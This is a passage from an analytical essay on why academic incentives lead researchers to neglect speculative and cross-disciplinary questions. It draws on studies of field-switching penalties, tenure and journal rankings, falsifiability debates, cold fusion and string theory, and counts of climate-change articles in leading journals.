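The need for COVID-19 research was obvious, new data arrived daily, and other scientists could check many results within months. Thousands of people also moved into the field at once, so nobody had to wait long for colleagues who could referee or cite their papers. A speculative question usually has none of these advantages, and researchers may disagree about whether it is important. The pandemic therefore shows that what researchers lose by changing field cannot explain neglect by itself, since they will accept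 the loss in large numbers when an audience is waiting for their results.

### Training across disciplines

Researchers might lose less by changing field early, before they have built much expertise or reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme.

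With grades, test scores and other differences held constant, the average pivot lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.80 percentage points, from a baseline of 15.0 per cent. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale would have had the same effect. The penalty seemed to be smaller for applicants with a recommender from the new discipline, but this difference could have been due to chance under the main measure of distance.

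Among students who enrolled, the average student who had changed subject was 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time than one who had stayed in the same subject. Those who changed had no clear advantage in publications or citations, either on average or among the most successful students. Xiang and colleagues say they cannot show that changing subject caused the slower graduation, and the data come from one university.

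These losses are modest, and more than a third of applicants were willing to risk them. But every applicant was trying to enter a discipline that already had a doctoral programme. Someone who wants to study a question that no field covers must choose a department and then persuade it that the question belongs there.

Established researchers who work across disciplines can gain recognition, but they tend to publish less. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of a paper that appeared in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and their 32,000 articles. Scientists whose work drew on more varied and more distant disciplines published fewer papers but were cited more. The draft describes interdisciplinary research as high-risk and high-reward, and suggests several reasons for the lower output, including the effort of mastering unfamiliar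 ideas, disagreements between collaborators and slower peer review.

This finding is compatible with the pivot study, in which distant moves brought fewer citations, because one study measures the breadth of a scientist's body of work and the other measures how far a new paper departs from her earlier work. A scientist who has combined chemistry and geology for twenty years has a broad body of work, but her next paper may involve hardly any pivot. Where universities have hired people who already span the relevant disciplines, those people may therefore lose the least by taking up a cross-disciplinary question.

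In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 32,977 researchers who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track jobs at American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1, with higher scores for work that drew on more varied and more distant fields. In four of five broad areas, a 0.1 higher score was associated with 10.5 to 13.1 per cent lower odds of a job at a top 5 per cent university. Mathematics and computing was the exception.

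Interdisciplinary training was a disadvantage mainly for people who sought posts in the field of their doctorate. It made little difference to those who moved to another field, and in two areas it slightly raised the chance of a distant move to a top university. Researchers who had changed field made up 29.6 per cent of new hires at the top 5 per cent of universities, compared with 22.0 per cent in the sample as a whole.

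This suggests that leading departments do not simply refuse outsiders. They may prefer a recognisable specialist, even one from another field, to a candidate from their own field whose work spans several. Zheng and colleagues found that existing staff at leading universities were themselves less interdisciplinary, and that recruits with a narrower focus did work closer to their new colleagues'. But the study includes only people who got a tenure-track job, so it cannot show how many interdisciplinary graduates or people hoping to change field never got one.

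### Tenure clocks

American universities typically decide whether to give a researcher tenure, a permanent post, in about her sixth year. Referees at other universities need her papers some months earlier, so she has roughly five years to build a record. Suppose a paper in her own field takes two years from idea to publication, and moving to a distant field adds two years of learning. When the referees begin reading, her first paper could have been out for three years if she stayed in her field, but only one if she moved. Interdisciplinary papers also tend to gather citations slowly at first, which would widen the gap. If a question takes ten years to yield anything publishable, she will have nothing to show the referees.

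Researchers on a tenure clock can still work on some slow questions. Astronomers may wait decades for data from a planned space telescope, but in the meantime they can publish papers on its instruments and simulations of what it might detect. Other astronomers know how to judge those papers. The tenure clock does more harm when a slow question also falls outside any discipline, because nobody has agreed on what counts as progress before the answer arrives.

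*Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, a foundation that funds physics research, points out that many researchers have tenure. They could take up slow questions without fear of dismissal. But tenure does not protect their students and postdocs, or give researchers the expertise they lack in a new field. In a separate project, one of the researchers behind *Prominent but Less Productive* interviewed tenured scholars who had won fellowships for formal training in another discipline. Some still said the work took longer, and one described having to think through "two separate disciplinary concerns" before finishing an article.

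It is unclear whether senior researchers lose more by moving than junior ones. In Hill and colleagues' data for 2010, the penalty was 6.4 points at the start of a career and about 0.1 points larger for each additional year, which makes it roughly a third larger after twenty years. But when they compared each researcher's own papers, and included only people who had published equally often, the estimate was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career and 3.1 points after ten. In either case, a tenured professor can better withstand the loss, but by then she has usually spent well over a decade training and publishing in her original discipline, which hired and promoted her for that work.

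## How disciplines treat questions that look untestable

A researcher who is willing to change fields despite the drawbacks may still hear that her new question isn't scientific because nobody can test the answer. This objection can mean several things, and some versions of it would also apply to work that scientists respect.

### Four complaints about testing

Consider four claims about dams:

- "Some dam, somewhere, will one day fail because of a flaw no engineer has thought of." No observation could refute this, because however long we wait, the failure could still come later.
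- "Dams of this design fail less than once in ten million years of service." This is definite, but nobody can test it now because too few such dams exist.
- "This dam has a weakness that will destroy it within 100 years." Time will tell, but possibly after engineers have copied the design.
- "Dams of this kind are fundamentally unsafe." This is too vague to test until somebody says what would count as unsafe.

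The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the best-known criterion for such cases in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. He held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something we could conceivably observe. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted this prediction by measuring a different angle. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Adler's followers could use such feelings to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child.

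Popper's criterion rules out the claim about some dam, somewhere, and also the vague claim, at least until its author makes it precise. The claim about the next 100 years passes easily, since a century without a failure would refute it. The failure rate is harder to classify, because no run of failures strictly contradicts a statement of probability. Popper answered that scientists should agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. They could do so with enough dams, and his criterion does not require that the dams already exist.

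A speculative or long-horizon claim can usually be falsified if it specifies an event and a date. The objection that a claim is unfalsifiable is stronger when the claim gives the probability of a single event. If an engineer gives one dam a 10 per cent chance of failing this century, neither its failure nor its survival refutes her. Reviewers can still score her forecasts for many dams together, but someone who forecasts a unique catastrophe has no set of similar forecasts to score.

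Popper did not consider unfalsifiable ideas worthless. Atomism, for instance, was speculation for more than two thousand years before anyone could test it. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out a well-known weakness in Popper's criterion of falsifiability. Scientists test a theory together with assumptions about their instruments and surroundings, so they can often blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions. Whether a theory counts as refuted then depends partly on the judgement of the people who work on it.

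### Hardness and importance

Most researchers judge a colleague's work by the standards of their discipline and seldom by Popper's criterion of falsifiability. *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (Akerlof, 2020) argues that the standards in economics reward "hard" work over "soft" work, and that economists therefore ignore important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. "Hard" here means precise and formal. A mathematical model is harder than a verbal argument, and a statistical estimate is harder than a set of interviews.

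To see how this could lead to neglect, suppose a committee scores topics out of ten for hardness and importance. Topic A gets 9 for hardness and 3 for importance, and topic B gets the reverse. If hardness carries 70 per cent of the weight, A scores 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and B scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8. With equal weights, both score 6. Under the 70 per cent rule, even a 10 for importance would raise B only to 5.1, so B's supporters would gain more by finding a more formal way to study it than by showing that it matters more than people thought.

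Akerlof's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. In *Sins of Omission*, the slides for an earlier talk, Akerlof (2017) argued that neither of economists' usual methods could have predicted it. Theorists took a standard model of the economy and changed one assumption at a time, but the crisis arose from several departures from that model interacting. Statisticians needed data on large financial firms close to collapse, but such firms are rare and their managers hide the firms' weaknesses. Predicting the crisis would have required someone to examine the evidence more like a detective, which economists had little incentive to do. However, this is easier to see after a crash than before one, and the example doesn't establish that softer research would have given a useful warning.

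A blog post, *Akerlof 2020* (2020), summarises Akerlof's three reasons for economists' bias towards hardness. Economists want a high place in the hierarchy of sciences, with physics as their model. Evaluators find hardness easier to judge than importance. And the profession attracts people who like mathematics, who then choose others like themselves. The post argues that Akerlof understates how difficult reform would be because he leaves out network effects, which would put an economist who changed methods alone at a disadvantage.

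Survey evidence suggests that economists don't simply prefer hardness. Andre and Falk (2025), in *What's Worth Knowing?*, surveyed about 8,000 economists around the world. Most wanted research to be more relevant to policy, even if that meant somewhat less pure theory and less rigorous identification of causes. Most also wanted it to be more multidisciplinary and more disruptive. Editors and reviewers at the best journals largely agreed. In a second survey of about 1,100 economists, most underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted these changes, and many said that strategic concerns such as publishing well were central to their choice of projects.

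Economists could therefore be avoiding soft topics because they wrongly believe their colleagues would disapprove. That mistake could produce the same neglect as Akerlof's selection story, which predicts that economists would be more satisfied than their questionnaire responses suggest. But respondents can endorse riskier research without having to act on it. An editor who wants the discipline to be more disruptive may still reject a disruptive paper because its evidence is weak.

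A referee may also be right to reject a speculative paper. In *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, Noy and Noy (2022) agree with Akerlof but concede that strict standards have benefits. Economists are less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and they state their mechanisms more precisely. A referee can find an error in a proof whether or not she likes its conclusion. The people most eager to write about an alarming possibility may not be the most careful, and if a discipline relaxes that standard for important topics, its members must decide which weak arguments to accept. Fashion or politics may influence their decisions.

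Noy and Noy argue that economists are too rigid about evidence. Work that falls short of the standard for causal inference tends to be dismissed or to end up in lesser journals, they say, yet a description or an expert's forecast can be informative when there is hardly any other evidence. They blame this attitude for economists' limited work on very long-term questions, including climate change. They also consider that economists may not have heard the case for studying the far future, or may follow the interests of governments and international institutions. They think economists' unfamiliarity with the case matters, but that explaining it to them would not be enough. This is their informed opinion, and they have no data that separate the explanations.

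### The reputation trap

Hardness bias makes some topics unrewarding, but merely showing interest in others can damage a researcher's reputation. The philosopher Huw Price calls this a reputation trap. Other researchers avoid the subject for fear of losing their standing, and nobody listens to those who work on it because they have already lost theirs. His example in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price 2022) is cold fusion.

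In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that the subject had become "a pariah field, cast out by the scientific establishment". He added that its papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, and that its members hesitated to criticise one another for fear of helping their opponents, which let bad work flourish. If Goodstein was right, excluding a field can make its work worse, which then makes the exclusion seem justified.

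Price thinks the reasoning behind the trap is circular. Scientists ignore new positive results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because early attempts to reproduce it failed. But those failures were only provisional evidence, which the new results would overturn if they hold up. He grants that reputation traps usefully protect the stability that ordinary science needs, but he objects to using them where wrongly dismissing a claim would do great harm, as it would with a source of clean energy or an early sign of catastrophe. Messinger and colleagues turn this into a rule that the bar for considering a claim should fall as the stakes rise. They say they are not neutral, since some of them work in the field.

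Scientists also had ordinary reasons for doubting cold fusion. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to an essay by Price, points out that nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Price's record as a forecaster is also a reason for caution. In 2015 he was encouraged by the reactor of an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, who later sued his backers and withdrew the case. Price admits that what emerged from it "did not inspire great confidence". Google spent about $10 million on cold fusion research from 2015 and found no evidence of the effect Fleischmann and Pons had claimed, although Price remained optimistic about related work.

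Price thinks investigating a false claim costs little. This is reasonable for one claim, but a thousand investigations on Google's scale would cost $10 billion, and applying his rule requires some way to choose among the many improbable ideas that would matter enormously if true. Reputation is a crude but quick way to choose.

Questions with a bad reputation sometimes still receive official support. In 2004, reviewers for the US Department of Energy were nearly unanimous that agencies should consider well-designed proposals on specific questions about cold fusion. Some researchers say this led to little funding, but the European Union later gave two projects a total of about €9.7 million.

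Scientists tested cold fusion, so a subject can become disreputable even if it is testable. Price was also thinking of questions with less evidence. In 2012, while planning the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the investor Jaan Tallinn, he remarked that people regarded some of its subjects as "a bit flakey". They hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make those subjects more respectable. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie describes reputation as one of several pressures toward caution, so this would address only part of the problem.

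### Drawing the border

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn examined what scientists said to exclude rivals from science, rather than looking for one feature that separates science from everything else. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall argued against religious authority, he stressed that science was practical and rested on observation. When he distinguished science from engineering, he stressed instead that it was theoretical and worth pursuing whether or not it was useful.

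Both descriptions fit some science. Gieryn argued that scientists choose whichever description helps them extend their authority, exclude a competitor or protect their independence. He called this boundary-work. If he is right, a discipline may demand testability from outsiders while tolerating untested ideas from its own members.

A discipline's border can serve its members' interests without being arbitrary. Gieryn also describes how anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh opposed phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character. The phrenologist George Combe failed to win the university's chair of logic. The anatomists had a professional interest in keeping phrenologists out, but they were also right that the doctrine was false.

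### Quantum foundations and string theory

Two well-documented cases both come from physics, so the contrast between them does not depend on differences between, for example, physicists and economists.

In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, because particles must have definite properties that the theory leaves out. For almost thirty years nobody knew how to test this by experiment, and most physicists left such questions alone. In 1964 John Bell proved that if particles have such properties and no influence travels faster than light, certain correlations between distant measurements cannot exceed a limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit.

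John Clauser, who had trained in astrophysics, helped turn Bell's theorem into a practical experiment and carried it out at Berkeley with Stuart Freedman. They sent pairs of photons from calcium atoms through two polarizing filters and counted how often both photons got through. In their 1972 paper, they subtracted the rate with the filters at 67.5 degrees to each other from the rate at 22.5 degrees, then divided by the rate with no filters. Given an additional assumption about the detectors, theories of the kind Einstein wanted allowed a result of at most 0.25. Freedman and Clauser measured 0.300, with an uncertainty of 0.008, which agreed with quantum mechanics.

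Clauser never got the professorship he wanted, and in 1975 he went to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to work on plasma physics. In *Early History of Bell's Theorem* (2002), he recalled a stigma against anyone who questioned the foundations of quantum theory. The historian David Kaiser, in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), describes potential employers who doubted that such work was real physics. Clauser's experiments had hurt his job prospects, but he shared the Nobel Prize for them in 2022.

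Stigma may not explain all of this. The American job market for physicists had collapsed around 1970, and Clauser had changed field. Most physicists were also sure that quantum mechanics would pass the test, and in Gross and Bergstrom's model of grant review, peers see little value in testing what they already believe. Clauser did have support from Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, who let him spend part of his time at Berkeley on the experiment.

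String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. In the theory's usual form, seeing the strings directly would take energies of around 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts, about 10¹⁵ times those of the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can test it that way now, but that alone does not make it unscientific by Popper's criterion. Some critics make the more serious complaint that no observation could refute the theory, because it may have 10⁵⁰⁰ or more solutions, each describing a different possible universe, and almost anything physicists observe might fit one of them.

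String theory became one of the largest areas of theoretical physics despite being hard to test by experiment. The physicist Lee Smolin complained in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that it dominated hiring in fundamental theory at leading American universities. After Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed it as a theory of gravity in 1974, few others joined them, and Schwarz spent more than a decade at Caltech without a professorship. In 1984 he and Michael Green showed that certain versions of the theory lacked a mathematical inconsistency that many physicists had expected. Physicists then took it up in large numbers, although it was no easier to test than before.

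String theorists could check each other's work without experiments. In 1991 a group used ideas from string theory to count curves of various kinds on a geometrical space. For one kind they got 317,206,375, while two mathematicians using a conventional method had got a different number. The mathematicians found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched. This result let specialists recognise good work before any experiment, although it is not evidence that particles are strings.

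In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid defends physicists' confidence in string theory without relying on experimental tests of it. He argues that physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none as good, that the theory explains things it was not designed to explain, and that earlier theories with similar advantages often passed their tests later. The first argument is weaker if most of the available jobs go to string theorists, because fewer people are then looking for alternatives.

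### What the comparison suggests

The table includes cold fusion, and divides the two physics cases at the point where something changed. Its third column is a rough judgement.

| Subject | Could experiments test it? | Did physicists have accepted ways to judge the work? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum foundations before 1964 | Not in any known way | Few | Little attention |
| Quantum foundations in the 1970s | Yes | Some | A small field, with risks to careers |
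| String theory, 1974 to 1984 | Not directly | Some, with doubts about its consistency | Little attention |
| String theory after 1984 | Not directly | Many | A large field |
| Cold fusion after 1989 | Yes | Many, but they seldom used them after the early failures | Mostly shunned |

Untestability does not predict neglect in these cases. Quantum foundations stayed marginal for years after becoming testable, while string theory grew without becoming testable. A better predictor might be whether a discipline's members can judge the work by their accepted methods, which would explain the change in 1984. It would not explain the neglect of cold fusion, because physicists and chemists had suitable methods but the subject had lost its reputation.

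Two chosen cases are weak evidence. Clauser's story is famous because he won, and we hear much less about people who ruined their careers over questions that led nowhere. String theory is unusual among speculative ideas in having so many eminent supporters, and their support may have mattered as much as the mathematics. The explanation also becomes circular if we decide that a field had accepted methods because we know it flourished. A fairer test would have judges rate many questions without knowing what became of them.

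Economics offers a similarly imperfect comparison. Noy and Noy report that economists have worked productively on the distant future when they could approach it through theory. In 1928 Frank Ramsey published a mathematical account of how much a nation should save for later generations, and theorists have since modelled long-run growth and catastrophic risk. Economists have done much less work on which institutions would best protect people if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Ramsey could treat his question as a problem in mathematics, but someone studying these institutions would have to combine forecasts, recent evidence and theoretical argument. Noy and Noy think the result would be too speculative to count as hard.

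## How journals and departments limit what counts as a contribution

An economist whose colleagues accept her method may still have to publish the result in a leading journal, because departments judge a paper partly by where it appears. A discipline's leading journals therefore influence which questions its members can study without harming their careers. Work that starts from a practical problem or falls between disciplines may be at the greatest disadvantage, because editors can regard it as outside their field.

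### From a journal's scope to a permanent post

Suppose an economist and a crop scientist write a paper on how farmers will adapt to a warmer climate. The editor of a leading economics journal may reject it at once as outside the journal's scope if it seems to be mainly about crops. If the editor sends it out for review, the referees are economists who judge it by what it adds to economics. They may find the economics routine, even though the paper is useful because it combines economics with crop science. The two then publish it in an interdisciplinary journal. Some years later the economist comes up for promotion. Few of her senior colleagues know the subject, so they judge the paper by the journal's standing and give it little weight. Her students notice this and choose other topics.

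The editor, the referees and the department can exclude a question without disliking it, because each applies a standard that is reasonable for most papers.

Business schools have written some of these standards down. The Financial Times ranks MBA programmes partly by how often each school's staff publish in a list of 50 journals, the FT50. According to RRBM, a network that promotes responsible research in business and management, being listed brings a journal prestige and subscriptions, and some scholars are paid for publishing in one of the 50. When the newspaper invited opinions on which journals to include, editors campaigned for votes. Rhodes and Pullen (2026) report in *Elitist journal lists undermine the social purpose of business schools* that the newspaper then announced its first update in a decade. A journal founded in 2017 to cover a new subject would have had to wait until 2026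 to be considered for the list.

Times Higher Education's *Journal lists advance both rigour and relevance* defends the lists, arguing that they replaced a system in which careers depended on patronage and personal networks, and that outsiders can at least see what a list rewards. Getting rid of lists might not change much. Brooks and Farkas (2026) report that when institutions ask groups of staff to read and rate their colleagues' published papers, the groups' ratings often end up close to those on the journal list.

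### What a journal ranking rewards

Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011), in *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, examined the journal rankings of Britain's Association of Business Schools, which run from 1 to 4, with a further rank, 4*, for the "World Elite". They measured the range of disciplines within each rank as the average distance, from 0 to 1, between the subjects of two journals picked at random. This resembles Bromham and colleagues' measure for Australian grant proposals, except that the distances come from citation patterns.

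Diversity fell with each higher rank, from 0.78 in rank 1 to 0.57 in rank 4*. The top rank concentrated on management, business and finance, while lower ranks also included subjects such as geography, psychology and the environment. Rafols and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop comes from the number of journals in each rank, because they could classify only 21 in the top rank, compared with 166 in rank 2.

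A list made for business schools predictably puts business journals at the top. But universities had also placed many innovation studies researchers, who examine the causes and consequences of new technology, in or alongside business schools. Rafols and colleagues therefore compared papers from three innovation centres and three leading business schools, published from 2006 to 2010. The innovation centres' papers covered more diverse subjects. In the table, rank 4* counts as 5, and the last column gives less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists.

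| Unit | Mean journal rank | Papers in ranked journals | Citations per paper | Adjusted citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 2.82 | 43% | 2.69 | 0.18 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 2.65 | 51% | 5.11 | 0.12 |
| Manchester (innovation) | 2.54 | 74% | 3.50 | 0.09 |
| Imperial (business) | 3.36 | 69% | 5.30 | 0.13 |
| Warwick (business) | 3.01 | 79% | 2.91 | 0.07 |
| London (business) | 3.92 | 93% | 5.04 | 0.11 |

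All three business schools score higher than all three innovation centres on journal rank. On citations, however, Sussex is about level with Imperial and London, and Edinburgh comes first when the figures are adjusted. A more conventional adjustment, which divides each paper's citations by the average for its field, puts Imperial and London in front again, though not clearly ahead of Sussex.

Six units are a small sample, and the margins of error on the citation averages are wide. Four of the five researchers worked at the Sussex centre, so they were studying a ranking that put their own employer at a disadvantage. The data support the claim that judging interdisciplinary work by journal rank and by citations can produce very different results, but they don't establish which result is right.

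A modest difference in journal rank can lead to a large difference in funding. Britain's national research assessment did not officially use journal rankings, but several studies found that the rank of a department's journals was by far the best predictor of its 2008 result. The funding formula weighted work in the four quality grades at 0, 1, 3 and 9. If assessors simply followed the journal rankings, London's mean rank, about 1.5 times Manchester's, would earn it about 2.2 times as much funding.

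Many of the innovation researchers' papers would not count at all. Someone who needed four papers in ranked journals would have to write about nine at Edinburgh's rate, but only four or five at London's. Rafols and colleagues thought it more likely that innovation researchers would switch to conventional business topics, but their study did not follow anyone long enough to test this prediction.

### The top five in economics

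Economics has a much shorter list of journals, the "top five": *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) tracked economists whom the 35 leading American departments hired onto the tenure track between 1996 and 2010. Between 26 and 31 per cent of them got tenure in their first job, depending on the department's rank.

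Heckman and Moktan then estimated how the chance of tenure varied with where candidates had published. They held constant each candidate's total number of publications, citations to those publications, number of co-authors and quality of graduate school, among other things.

| Publications | Predicted chance of tenure in first job |
|---|---|
| One article in a top-five journal | 29% |
| Two articles in top-five journals | 43% |
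| Three or more articles in top-five journals | 63% |
| Two articles in leading specialist journals | 24% |

The last row gives the highest figure for any number of articles outside the top five. Candidates with top-five articles also got tenure sooner. In any given year, a candidate with three such articles was 4.7 times as likely to get tenure as a similar candidate with none.

To check whether articles in the top-five journals are simply better, Heckman and Moktan sorted economists with at least three articles by how often other researchers had cited their work by 2018. People in the most-cited quarter who had no top-five article had a chance of tenure similar to or lower than that of people in the least-cited quarter who had one. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences between departments. A tenure committee in 2005 also could not have known how many citations a recent paper would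 have by 2018, so the journal's name may have been among the best evidence available.

Young economists believe that a journal's name matters apart from the quality of the paper. Heckman and Moktan asked junior staff at the top 50 departments to imagine two candidates with equally good papers, one published only in the top five journals and the other only elsewhere. On average, the 308 who replied, 40 per cent of those asked, put the first candidate's chance of getting tenure ahead of the second at about 90 per cent. The survey measured perceptions rather than actual tenure decisions.

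The top five economics journals have also become harder to get into, accepting 15 per cent of submissions in 1980 and 6 per cent in 2012. An author whose submissions had an average chance would have needed about seven attempts for each acceptance in 1980 and about 17 in 2012. An economist with six years to earn tenure has good reason to choose a topic that referees will readily accept.

In a column, Heckman and Moktan (2018) argue that economists cater to the tastes of editors, who often serve for many years, and prefer follow-up work because it is easier to judge. Heckman had edited one of the top five economics journals, so he knew the system well. But the tenure data record only where economists published and cannot show which questions they avoided. In principle, general-interest journals could even help a neglected question by bringing it to the attention of the whole discipline.

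### Fifty-seven articles on climate change

Climate change can be used to test whether the leading economics journals gave attention to a problem that other scientists had already shown to be real. In its first report, in 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded that human activity was substantially increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In 2015 governments agreed in Paris to limit warming to well below 2°C. The warming itself was no longer speculative, though its economic consequences remain a cross-disciplinary, long-horizon question.

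For *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?*, Oswald and Stern searched nine general economics journals, including the top five, in August 2019. They searched the Web of Science, a database of publications, for "climate", "carbon" or "warming", then removed irrelevant results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations or the "warm glow" of giving. To count only standard research articles, they also excluded presidential addresses, book reviews, comments, replies, special issues and the conference papers that the *American Economic Review* publishes.

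Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) reports that, of about 77,000 articles the journals had published, 57 were on climate change, or about 0.07 per cent. The *American Economic Review* had published 19, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, then the most cited journal in economics, had published none.

The percentage makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was. The 77,000 articles from nine journals presumably include many from decades when hardly anyone was worried about warming. Economists might also take up an unusual topic in special issues and conference papers, so excluding these could remove a disproportionate share of the climate research. Even so, a few dozen articles is very little for a problem of this size, and those exclusions would not explain why the *Quarterly Journal* had no ordinary article on warming.

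Oswald and Stern suspected that economics was stuck in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. Economists want to please referees, and since few referees work on climate change, few economists write about it. As in the models with an entry threshold, everyone might be willing to write about it if enough others did so first. Oswald and Stern wanted editors and senior professors to create new incentives to change this.

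This diagnosis fits the numbers, but they would also fit if economists had written many papers on climate change that the journals rejected, or if specialists had preferred to send their work elsewhere. The search covered only published articles, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Oswald and Stern also complained that too much economic modelling had forced climate change into familiar structures, a problem that counting articles would not reveal.

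### Management, sociology and political science

Economics was not unusual. In *Why Have the Leading Journals in Management (and Other Social Sciences) Failed*, Goodall (2008) had already searched 30 top journals in each of four disciplines, from 1970 to 2006, for "global warming" or "climate change" in titles, abstracts and keywords.

| Discipline | Articles on climate change | All articles | Share |
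|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 9 | 31,000 | 0.03% |
| Political science | 11 | 30,000 | 0.04% |
| Economics | 63 | 51,000 | 0.12% |
| Sociology | 40 | 25,000 | 0.16% |

The most prestigious journals had even less on the subject. The two leading journals in management, the two in political science and the three in sociology had no articles on it.

Goodall also found that social scientists were publishing plenty of work on climate change in other journals, so the shortage was greatest in the top ones. Of five possible explanations, she emphasised the time ideas take to get from peripheral publications to elite ones. The coverage of pollution, a major public concern since the 1970s, offers some support for this. The top management journals were evidently open to environmental subjects, since 45 of their articles mentioned pollution, five times as many as mentioned climate change.

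If delay was the main problem, coverage should have improved later. In *Business as usual won't help business schools solve the climate crisis*, Goodall and Hill (2019) repeated the search for 2007 to 2019 and found that less than half a per cent of 25,277 articles in the top management journals mentioned climate change. They thought the situation had scarcely improved, but the four journals with the most such articles together published 54, which alone is 0.21 per cent of the total and about seven times the earlier share. Coverage therefore rose considerably from almost nothing, but remained tiny. The seven journals of the Academy of Management, the field's main scholarly association, published about 6,000 articles, of which only six mentioned climate change.

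Goodall and Hill argue that business journals' focus on advancing theory leaves little room for research that starts from a problem. They add that promotion in business schools depends on publishing in these journals, so a researcher who starts from a problem risks not being promoted.

Other important subjects also received little attention. Oswald and Stern cite a count by Goodall and Oswald, who found 11 articles on species decline and biodiversity among about 47,000 published in the FT50 journals since 2000. *Not Even Trying to Change the World*, a 2021 essay, coded about 5,500 articles in top management journals from 2008 to 2018 and found that 2.8 per cent critically addressed "grand challenges" such as inequality, racism and climate change. That figure depends on what the coders accepted as critical. An accounting journal could also reasonably publish nothing on biodiversity, so the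 case against the leading journals is strongest for subjects that clearly belong to their disciplines.

### The reply from environmental economics

Oswald and Stern left out the specialist journals, where most economists who study the environment publish. Economics Observatory ran the same search terms on three of them in September 2021 and found 1,595 articles: 306 in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*, 92 in the *Journal of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists*, and 1,197 in *Ecological Economics*. *Ecological Economics* serves a related but distinct field. Excluding it leaves 398 articles, about seven times the 57 in the general journals.

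Economists had also worked on the subject for a long time. Economics Observatory traces the 2°C target to papers by William Nordhaus from 1975 and 1977. In 1991 he contributed to a policy forum on global warming in the *Economic Journal*, one of the nine journals in Oswald and Stern's search. He later won the Nobel Prize in economics.

By 2019, a community of specialist economists had been studying climate change for decades and had influenced international policy, but someone who read only the top five economics journals would have seen almost none of this work.

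This reply answers the charge that economists ignored climate change, but only part of the complaint about incentives. If departments give specialist articles less weight, the careers of economists who study the climate may suffer. Heckman and Moktan's tenure estimates suggest this, although their nine specialist fields for classifying journals did not include environmental economics. In sociology, *Organizational sociology that does not address climate change has little future* (Work in Progress, 2014) complained that nearly all the leading organizational sociologists concerned with climate change worked in second-tier departments or research centres. They rarely published in the top journals, and their students rarely got jobs in the top ten departments. This is one writer's account, with no comparison group, and some of those scholars may have worked in less prestigious departments before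 they took up the subject.

### After 2019

Economics Observatory also repeated Oswald and Stern's search of the general journals, and concluded that things had "improved somewhat".

| Journal | August 2019 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| *American Economic Review* | 19 | 65 |
| *Economic Journal* | 9 | 22 |
| *Journal of Political Economy* | 9 | 14 |
| *Journal of the European Economic Association* | 8 | 11 |
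| *Economica* | 4 | 9 |
| *Review of Economic Studies* | 3 | 10 |
| *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* | 3 | 7 |
| *Econometrica* | 2 | 2 |
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 57 | 141 |

These journals may well have published more on climate change, but the two counts cannot show how much more. Taken literally, they imply more articles in two years than in all the years before. The later search, however, included conference papers, which Oswald and Stern had excluded, and its notes don't mention any sorting by hand. The *American Economic Review*, whose conference papers were among those excluded, accounts for 46 of the 84 extra articles. The other eight journals together went from 38 to 76, and irrelevant matches could explain some of that increase.

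Any rise also began before Oswald and Stern complained. Economics Observatory reports that economists had been publishing more on climate change since about 2000, in both general and specialist journals, and that the leading general journals had been citing more of the specialist work. In *Economists and the climate*, Sterner, Ewald and Sterner (2024) still saw the change as limited, describing environmental economists as "very engaged" with climate change and interest from mainstream economics as "moderate".

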